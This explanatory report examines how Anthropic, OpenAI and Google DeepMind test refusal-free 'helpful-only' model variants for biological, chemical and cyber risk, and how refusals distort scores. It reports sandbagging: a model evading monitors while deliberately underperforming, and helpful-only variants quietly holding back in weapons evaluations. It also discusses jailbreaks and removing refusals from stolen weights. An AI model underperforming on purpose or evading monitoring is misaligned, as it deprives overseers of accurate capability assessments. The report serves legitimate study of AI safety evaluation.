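# Helpful-only model variants in frontier system cards: what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about biological, chemical and cyber testing

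## Why developers test models that do not refuse

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that is trained to follow instructions but lacks the public version's training to refuse harmful requests. AI developers build these versions to find out how much a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They share them only with a few outside testers, some of whom call them "railfree" models. The public learns about these tests mainly from system cards, the documents developers publish with new models to report each model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it.

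Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) publish documents of this kind in different forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, precautions for internal use, handling of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI revised it on three days in the month of its release. Anthropic publishes a card with each new model and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering all its deployed models. Google DeepMind puts full evaluation results in safety reports and summarizes them in shorter model cards.

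### What a refusal does to a test score

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse certain requests. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge but does not reliably erase it. If the model declines to answer a hard virology question during testing, the refusal lowers its score without showing whether it could have answered.

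The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes a 2026 test of whether a model could get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. The helpful-only variant set the highest score SecureBio had seen on the task. It reliably found a known method, though one that a malicious actor would find inconvenient in practice. A tester with access only to the launch version would have seen the refusal but could not have measured the model's ability to do the task.

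The launch version's refusals count as a safeguard, but safeguards can fail. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. An answer to a high-risk prompt is not always useful help, so this result measures how often the model refuses rather than how much harm it could cause. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may also be able to remove the refusals. Developers also use capability tests to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards. If refusals pull the score below the threshold, the developer may conclude that the model doesn't need strong safeguards because of refusals that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

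### Four meanings of "without safeguards"

Developers and reporters use phrases like "without safeguards" for at least four different set-ups.

The mildest change is to switch off the classifiers, which are separate systems that monitor a model's exchanges and block what looks dangerous, while leaving the model's own refusals in place. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card this way. It also reported that Astra, "without production safeguards", scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two benchmarks that test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A high score under these conditions is good evidence of ability, since refusals can only have lowered it. A middling score such as 42.4% is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused some of the tasks it did not complete.

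Some customers get a version with looser classifiers after the developer verifies their identity. Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its classifiers. OpenAI limited the public version of Astra to defensive work such as code review and planned wider access for trusted users in its Daybreak program, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Testing such a version measures what an approved customer can get from the product, but it cannot show the full extent of the model's ability because the model may still refuse some requests, though less often.

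A helpful-only variant has no classifiers around it and, in SecureBio's definition, no learned refusal behavior. Its score comes closest to a plain measure of what the model can do, because a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model did not know. However, the variant differs slightly from the model that is sold, and it may lack some of the finished model's abilities if the developer built it from an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and removing refusals does not prevent this. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without the monitors catching it when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

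Finally, a developer can train the model further, or fine-tune it, on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives such fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do before OpenAI releases a model's weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them too. The resulting score estimates what a skilled attacker with a private copy could achieve, but it overstates what customers can get from a hosted product that they cannot retrain. A small gain from fine-tuning is weak reassurance, because someone else might train the model better.

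### Three ways to score a refusal

Some testers lack a helpful-only variant, and even a helpful-only variant may refuse some questions, so testers have to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a test has n questions, and the model answers c correctly and refuses r. The table shows an invented example with 40 questions, 18 correct answers, 12 wrong answers and 10 refusals.

| Score | Formula | How it treats a refusal | Invented example |
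|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | c/n | as a wrong answer | 18/40 = 45% |
| Refusal-adjusted | (c + r)/n | as a correct answer | 28/40 = 70% |
| Refusal-excluded | c/(n − r) | leaves the question out | 18/30 = 60% |

If the model had answered all 40 questions, and its other answers had stayed the same, it would have scored between 45% (the raw score) and 70% (the refusal-adjusted score). The refusal-excluded score always falls within that range, but it assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered, which here means 6 right out of 10. That assumption could be too high or too low, since models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

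Suppose the developer treats 65% as a warning level, and a helpful-only variant takes the same test. If the variant gets 4 of the 10 refused questions right, it scores 22/40, or 55%. If it gets 9 right, it scores 27/40, or 67.5%, which exceeds the warning level. The refusing model's results fit both cases equally well. The range of possible scores has a width of r/n, which is 25 percentage points here. With a single refusal in 40 questions, it would be 2.5 points, and the choice of formula would hardly matter.

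Even the refusal-adjusted score, which OpenAI uses for some of Astra's biology results, is an upper limit only if the graders recognize every refusal. OpenAI now trains its models to give "safe completions", which can be general replies that leave out the hazardous detail. A grader may mark such a reply as wrong when the model held back. Then r is too small, and the supposed upper limit is too low.

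### The three frameworks

Each company has a framework that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes the principle behind its framework as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level, stricter protections follow.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind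 weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. At both levels, it promises at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that this promise does not depend on what competitors do. The policy's table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks, and Anthropic declines to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers legal reporting duties in separate documents.

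Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemistry. In cybersecurity, a High model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A Critical model can, unaided, find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it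 deploys a High model, and already during development for a Critical one. GPT-5.6 Sol was at High for cyber, but on August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI released Astra as a Critical model on September 3. Between those dates, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

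Google's thresholds are broader. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls them Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks applies when a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber CCL applies the same standard of severe harm to high-impact cyberattacks. Both definitions are unchanged from version 3.0 (2025). Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The 2026 version adds a Tracked Capability Level for CBRN attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". A GovAI staff member's analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that Google never explains where significant harm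 ends and severe harm begins. Whether a model has reached a threshold therefore depends heavily on Google's judgment of the test results.

The frameworks also differ on whether to test a model that does not refuse. OpenAI commits to testing a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which it says may require a separate model variant. Google DeepMind aims to assess what a model could do without mitigations, including safety fine-tuning. Its passage on drawing out a model's abilities lists supporting software, computing power and "other augmentations", but does not mention a version without refusals. Anthropic's list of required contents for a Risk Report includes capability evaluations of each model covered, but does not specify which version to test.

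### Four questions for every system card

Readers need to know four things to judge a published result, starting with which checkpoint the testers used. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a score from an early one may be a poor guide to the model that customers get. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported results for the one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch and for a railfree version of that checkpoint, so readers can compare the two.

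A developer may reduce refusals by leaving out refusal training, training the refusals away afterwards, or only using prompts that make the model more willing. These methods can leave different amounts of refusal behind, and some may also affect the model's abilities. A refusal rate published next to the score would show how much refusal remains, but not whether the model's abilities changed.

The third question is about elicitation, or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. They can use better prompts, tools, extra training, repeated attempts or more computing power. A low score after a single plain attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than the same score after weeks of work. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, and even then treat the result of any one round of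 testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

The last fact is whether the developer based its decision on the result. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence before recommending whether a model counts as High or Critical. A developer can run a careful test on a helpful-only variant and still base its decision on something else, such as expert opinion or a comparison with an earlier model. If a card leaves out any of these four facts, readers cannot tell whether the developer skipped the work or only failed to report it.

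## Anthropic's cards from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic's current approach to testing its models developed over the system cards it published between May 2025 and February 2026. Newer models have since replaced the ones these cards describe, and Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Mythos use the newer CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Anthropic has continued helpful-only testing, and its card for the later Claude Opus 5 reports a test of whether a helpful-only version could run an influence campaign on its own.

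The older thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. CBRN-3, like the later CB-1, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and it required ASL-3 protections. CBRN-4 applied to models that could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, and it required the stricter ASL-4 protections.

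### Which versions of Opus 4 Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 lists three kinds of snapshot, or checkpoint: several with broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the release candidates, which Anthropic intended to release. Anthropic generally repeated its evaluations on every snapshot, where possible both with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber tasks. Anthropic compiled all the scores in an internal report for the people deciding on safeguards, but the public card gives the final model's results unless it specifies otherwise.

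The card names the version for some of the biological tests:

| Test | Version tested | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial with novices | Claude "with safeguards removed" | Average score of 63%, against 25% without Claude |
| Three days of expert probing for ASL-3 | Helpful-only and standard | Substantially more risk in some steps, but critical errors remained |
| Two days of expert probing for ASL-4 | Several helpful-only snapshots | Unlikely to help experts to a seriously concerning degree |
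| Long virology task 1 | Helpful-only and final; the final model scored higher | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Highest score across snapshots | 0.72 |
| Tests of virology, weapons knowledge, DNA-order screening, laboratory skills, creative biology and computational biology | None named | Mixed |

Under the card's general rule, the scores in the last row come from the final model, which had refusal training. The card doesn't say how many questions the model refused in these tests, and refusals could have affected the result of at least one. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's warning level of 27. If the model had refused ten questions that it could have answered better than the experts, those refusals alone would explain the gap. Anthropic distrusted the result for a different reason, which was that human grading made the scores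 unreliable.

The first virology task shows that a helpful-only snapshot isn't always the most capable version. The card doesn't say whether the variants missed some later training or lost skill when Anthropic made them. Sonnet 4 refused part of the second task, so Anthropic used a helpful-only model derived from it for that part.

### The weapons-planning trial

The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic recruited participants through two companies, SepalAI and Mercor, and formed groups of 8 to 10 people. They had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with safeguards removed and with extended thinking and research tools available. Participants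 could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift (ratio to control) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53× under the same rubric.

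Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8×, and significant additional risk at 5×. Opus 4 was below both, but Anthropic judged it too close to the lower limit to rule out CBRN-3. Chance differences in the control group alone could have moved the result across that limit, which supports Anthropic's caution. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 2.8×. An average over 8 to 10 people has a standard error of four or five percentage points even if the ±13% is a standard deviation, which is the least worrying reading.

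The 5× level was impossible to reach in this trial because the control group scored 25%, so a perfect score would have been a 4× uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, was also impossible to reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores, which could be at most 0.75.

The 1.70× result for Sonnet 4 may be too low, because Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision to release Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections. Using an earlier snapshot is riskier when the result supports weaker safeguards, as it did here.

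Making a working weapon also takes much more than a written plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledged that such trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024, the company had run a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, and it found no sign that Claude helped. But the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be a smaller barrier than many experts believe, though eight people doing basic tasks can't show much either way.

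### How "unable to rule out" led to ASL-3

When Anthropic announced the decision on Opus 4, it explained that its policy required stronger protections even for a model that had not reached a threshold, if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore had to apply those protections if it could not show after the trial that Opus 4 was safely below CBRN-3, even if the trial did not show that the model was dangerous.

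Other tests also pointed towards ASL-3. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who had both helpful-only and standard versions, found substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon. On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 ability. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" and Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

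It's less clear how much the trial changed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put enhanced protections on its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they became mandatory and to start improving them. Opus 4 might therefore have launched under ASL-3 even if the trial had shown a much lower uplift. The tests probably mattered more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic left at ASL-2 because of its lower scores.

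### What changed with Opus 4.1 and 4.5

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and judged it too small an advance to require a new assessment. The company ran automated tests anyway, but did not conduct uplift trials or expert probing. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) does not identify which snapshot or variant produced its biology scores and refers readers to the Opus 4 card for its methods.

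Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, includes the same three kinds of snapshot. Anthropic still generally presented results from the final model, but many of the dangerous-capability results now came from whichever snapshot scored highest.

### Snapshots and scores in the Opus 4.6 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the highest score on every automated biology test from among several snapshots, including the final one and several helpful-only versions.

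Reporting the highest score makes it less likely that refusals or a weak snapshot will hide an ability, but it also raises scores slightly by chance. If five equally capable snapshots have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest will be about 3.5 points above their true level on average. This bias is reasonable in a safety test, but it makes comparisons between models less certain because Anthropic doesn't give the number of snapshots. The results can also come from different snapshots on different tests, so no single model necessarily had all the abilities in the published scores. The written results don't identify which snapshot produced each score. If Anthropic had published the final and helpful-only scores side by side, readers could have seen how much refusals affected the results.

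Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for the uplift trials and expert probing, which take longer. It compared automated test scores and concluded that this version was about as capable as the released model in the ways that mattered for risk. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic also reported that its automated tests for ASL-4 were largely saturated. Scores were too high to rule out dangerous ability, and two models with similar scores on a saturated test can still differ on harder work.

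The card describes elicitation in general terms. The model had search and research tools for knowledge questions and specialist tools for longer tasks. Anthropic studied failed attempts and rewrote its prompts in response. Anthropic used extended thinking in most of the evaluations, but the card's account of the biology tests does not give a limit on thinking or specify which of the model's four effort settings Anthropic used. The card does specify maximum effort for the main table of general benchmarks.

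Anthropic sampled each snapshot several times on tasks where the model uses tools over many steps, and it reported the best of five attempts on the long virology tasks. Scores can depend heavily on how attempts are combined. In the earlier card, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That argument is weaker for tasks where an attacker can check the results and keep the best one.

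Anthropic also looked for refusals and deliberate underperformance in the Opus 4.6 tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of one check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 test transcripts for signs of either behavior, using transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. In another experiment, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with refusing or with recognizing a test. The model's scores on two sets of laboratory biology questions did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no evidence that it was holding back. However, the questions were about ordinary laboratory work, and the model may have had little reason to refuse them.

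### The trials behind the CBRN-4 decision

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached or exceeded the warning levels on all ASL-3 tests except the one on evading DNA-order screening. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and mainly had to decide whether the model had reached CBRN-4. Because the automated tests could no longer rule this out, Anthropic relied mainly on the trials and expert probing. The decision therefore depended largely on results from the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

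In one trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. But the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided beforehand to count the result as a warning only if at least some participants succeeded fully.

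In the other trial, PhD-level experts wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the grading, which allowed for up to 18 critical failures. The groups with Claude got these results:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

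Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but said the different time limits might explain some of the gap. The results improve with each extra day, so the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of time. Experts using Opus 4.6 were still making several serious mistakes after three days.

Anthropic also lowered the warning level for this trial from an average of 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. It had treated an average below the old level as an important sign of growing ability. After further analysis and expert advice, it considered the new level more representative of the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The average for Opus 4.6 was above both levels, but the change increased its margin from 2.1 failures to 4.8.

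More than a dozen experts also tested the model. They found that it was useful for summarizing research and producing ideas quickly, but that it was overconfident, invented citations and had trouble telling good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic combined these findings with a quantitative risk model and concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the CBRN-4 threshold. The company said this conclusion was less clear than it would like, partly because restricted access to information limited its understanding of the state programs the threshold concerns.

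### How Anthropic made the helpful-only versions

The cards for Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 all define helpful-only snapshots as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". Harmlessness training is Anthropic's term for refusal training. "Removed" most naturally means that Anthropic took a model with this training and trained the refusals away, but it could also mean that Anthropic left this stage out of the model's training.

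The Opus 4 card mentions a helpful-only model "derived" from Sonnet 4, and the Opus 4.6 card describes one "obtained from an earlier snapshot". Both phrases suggest that Anthropic started from an existing model, but neither shows whether that model had already learned to refuse. The cards' accounts of the biology tests give no refusal rate for any helpful-only snapshot, so readers can't tell how much refusal remained.

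The description of the Opus 4 weapons-planning trial is even less precise. "Claude with safeguards removed" could mean a helpful-only model or a standard model without its classifiers. Anthropic probably meant a helpful-only model, since, according to the same card, it used such models to avoid refusals when they were available.

### Chemistry

There are no internal results on chemical weapons, so the questions about checkpoints, refusals and elicitation do not apply. Anthropic states in both the Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 cards that it did not run specific chemical evaluations itself because it prioritized biology. For Opus 4, it drew on chemical risk analysis by two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, but its description of that work gives no results and does not name the model versions they analyzed. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again relied on partners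 for chemical weapons assessments and monitored use of the model for chemical risks.

The ASL-3 decision on Opus 4 therefore rested on biological evidence, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covered chemical weapons. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers, they covered only biological weapons, and the company was still considering whether to extend them to other kinds.

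## Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos, 2026

Anthropic released four Claude Mythos models in 2026: Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Since Mythos 5, it has released each model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has classifiers that block most biology research and high-risk cyber work. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users.

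Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos at one point as having "no safeguards". This probably means only that it lacks Fable's extra classifiers, because the same card reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic therefore still needed a helpful-only version to find out how much the model could help with biological and chemical weapons.

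### Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4.6, which it released in February, but it did on Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, two experts in defense against chemical weapons probed the model. They found, much as the biologists had, that it made their work faster but did not offer new insights.

In biology, Anthropic ran another trial in which people wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the highest-scoring group with the model.

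Mythos Preview would have triggered the warning under the old threshold of 4.5 failures, but it was far from the threshold of 1.8 that Anthropic had adopted two months earlier.

In a second trial, participants used the model to develop whole scenarios with catastrophic potential. None produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible to carry out and highly dependent on the model's help, according to *CB Threat Models*, a companion page to the summary. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below CB-2, its threshold for replacing scarce expertise in developing novel weapons. The model tended to over-engineer and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

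### Which snapshots Anthropic tested

The Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards give more detail about versions than the Opus cards did, but the Mythos 5.1 card is the less clear of the two.

| Evidence | Version of Mythos 5 | Version of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert probing for weapons risks | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated CB-1 tests | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Helpful-only for "several scores", not identified |
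| Tabletop exercise on a crop disease | Final model | Unclear |
| Automated CB-2 tests | Final model | Final model |

The Mythos 5.1 card also contradicts itself. In the summary of findings (section 2.1.2), Anthropic states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot. In the detailed account (section 2.2.1), it states that it tested several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one with "harmlessness safeguards removed", because refusals tended to lower results in expert probing, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests. The detailed account is almost certainly correct, since Anthropic later discusses the flaws of the helpful-only version at some length. But anyone who reads only the summary will assume that the experts rated the model Anthropic released.

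Even the detailed account does not match scores to snapshots, so any of the four automated CB-1 scores could come from either version. This makes small differences between models hard to interpret. If Mythos 5.1 scores slightly lower than Mythos 5 on a virology test, for example, that could be because one score comes from a helpful-only model and the other from a model that refused a few questions.

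The methods description also mentions uplift trials, but the results include no comparison of people with and without Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that it may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier. It may have skipped them here, in which case the mention of them could be left over from an earlier card.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared automated scores to check that the helpful-only snapshot was about as capable as the released model. But for Mythos 5, Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that it "did not directly compare" the two versions but expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. Anthropic calls the Mythos 5.1 snapshot "earlier (but representative)" and does not describe a comparison that supports this. Neither Mythos card explains how Anthropic removed the refusals.

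### Results on known biological weapons

Three automated tests cover CB-1, the threshold for significant help with known weapons. The first, a set of long virology tasks, requires the model to plan a complex process from start to finish. The second, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions with images. The third is about evading DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

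| Test | Score of Mythos 5.1 | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| VCT | 0.58 | 0.221, the average for experts |
| DNA-order screening | All five criteria met for 1 of 10 targets | All five criteria met for all 10 targets by at least one method |

The first virology task seems to have stopped measuring progress. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on it in May 2025, slightly more than Mythos 5.1 did 16 months later, although Mythos 5.1 is far more capable. The task may no longer distinguish between strong models, Anthropic may have changed how it combines attempts, or the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 may have held back on part of the task.

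Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on the VCT, but its rank among recent models depends on the software used to run the test. Anthropic had just updated the VCT so that newer models could use different thinking and effort settings. Between the old version and the new one, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.01 below Mythos 5, a smaller gap than either of those shifts.

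Anthropic plans to stop using the screening test. The test's automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus, so any score, high or low, is weak evidence of a model's ability. Anthropic concluded that its recent models can evade some of the screening criteria but do not reliably succeed at the whole task.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities because it had "conservatively" treated earlier models that way and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than they are. It wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. The decision did not depend on these results, so the protections would probably have been the same if all four scores had been low. The confusion about snapshots therefore does little practical harm for CB-1. It matters much more for CB-2, where Anthropic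 concluded that the model did not have the ability in question.

### Refusals and lost quality in the helpful-only versions

Anthropic acknowledges that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 showed some tendency to "consider refusing or underperforming" on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use tasks have both peaceful and dangerous applications). It uses stronger wording for Mythos 5.1, whose helpful-only version "would occasionally refuse or underperform". In both cards, Anthropic says it believes that this does not significantly affect its conclusions. Its accounts of the biology tests do not give the size of the "small fraction" or identify the tasks.

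Anthropic's view is easy to defend for CB-1, because refusals would normally lower scores and Anthropic already assumes the model has reached this threshold. Refusals are also unlikely to explain the one low score. Even if the model had refused two of the ten screening targets and would otherwise have succeeded on both, its score would rise only from 1 to 3 out of 10, still far below the level of concern.

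It is harder to defend for CB-2. In expert probing, quiet underperformance is more troubling than an open refusal, which the expert can see and work around by rephrasing the request. A model that holds back on a harmful design problem might offer dull, familiar ideas, and the expert would probably conclude that it was bad at generating new ones. Anthropic gives weak ideation as one of its main reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so holding back could produce the same evidence as a lack of capability.

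Some evidence counts against this explanation. Experts reported a similar shortage of new ideas in earlier models. Mythos 5.1 also made mistakes in the crop-disease exercise, where it had no obvious reason to hold back. For instance, it failed to flag a tradeoff between resistance genes that the specialists noticed. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version of Mythos 5.1, although it does not report how often or on which tasks. These weaknesses seem likely to be real, but it is unclear how severe they would be in a model that was not holding back.

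The second problem is the helpful-only model's judgment. Experts found that Mythos 5.1 presented optimistic plans and told users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, but readily revised the plans when challenged. Some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew enough to question the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic suspects that such weaknesses are "somewhat more pronounced" in the helpful-only version than in the final model. This may be because a model trained to comply with every request also becomes more likely to go along with a bad plan.

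If Anthropic is right, the experts rated a model with worse judgment than the released one. Their ratings may therefore be too low for the threat of jailbreaks, since someone who jailbroke the released model would have the better version. The ratings may still be a fair guide to the threat of stolen weights, because a thief who trained the refusals away might end up with something closer to the version the experts tested.

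Anthropic could measure this gap by having the same experts give both versions harmless research problems of similar difficulty and compare the plans without knowing which version produced them. The crop-disease exercise would suit this purpose because Anthropic found that refusals did not lower Mythos 5's performance on it. Anthropic says the problem "modestly" reduces its confidence in the Mythos 5.1 assessment and that it is working on a remedy for future tests.

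### Mythos 5 and the crop-disease exercise

Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts developing a novel biological weapon and materially increase the team's chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold because it was weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors.

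The chemical evidence was also stronger than for Mythos Preview. Experts rated the help from Mythos 5 at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model while three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift for the first group, though a comparison group of three is very small. The model still made arithmetic errors, and it presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

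The most worrying result came from a trial with a harmless goal, protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Frontier Design Group paired six PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to devise a plan. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to the disease it causes. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

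Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had removed the advantage of specialist knowledge, which is close to what CB-2 describes. The exercise cannot establish that on its own. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. If the teams' backgrounds made no difference, two generalist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's reading, but six teams are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the specialists.

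Anthropic added protections while the answer was still unclear, releasing Fable 5 with new classifiers that restrict frontier biology research and pass blocked requests to the latest Claude Opus model. It still thought a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing its weights. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

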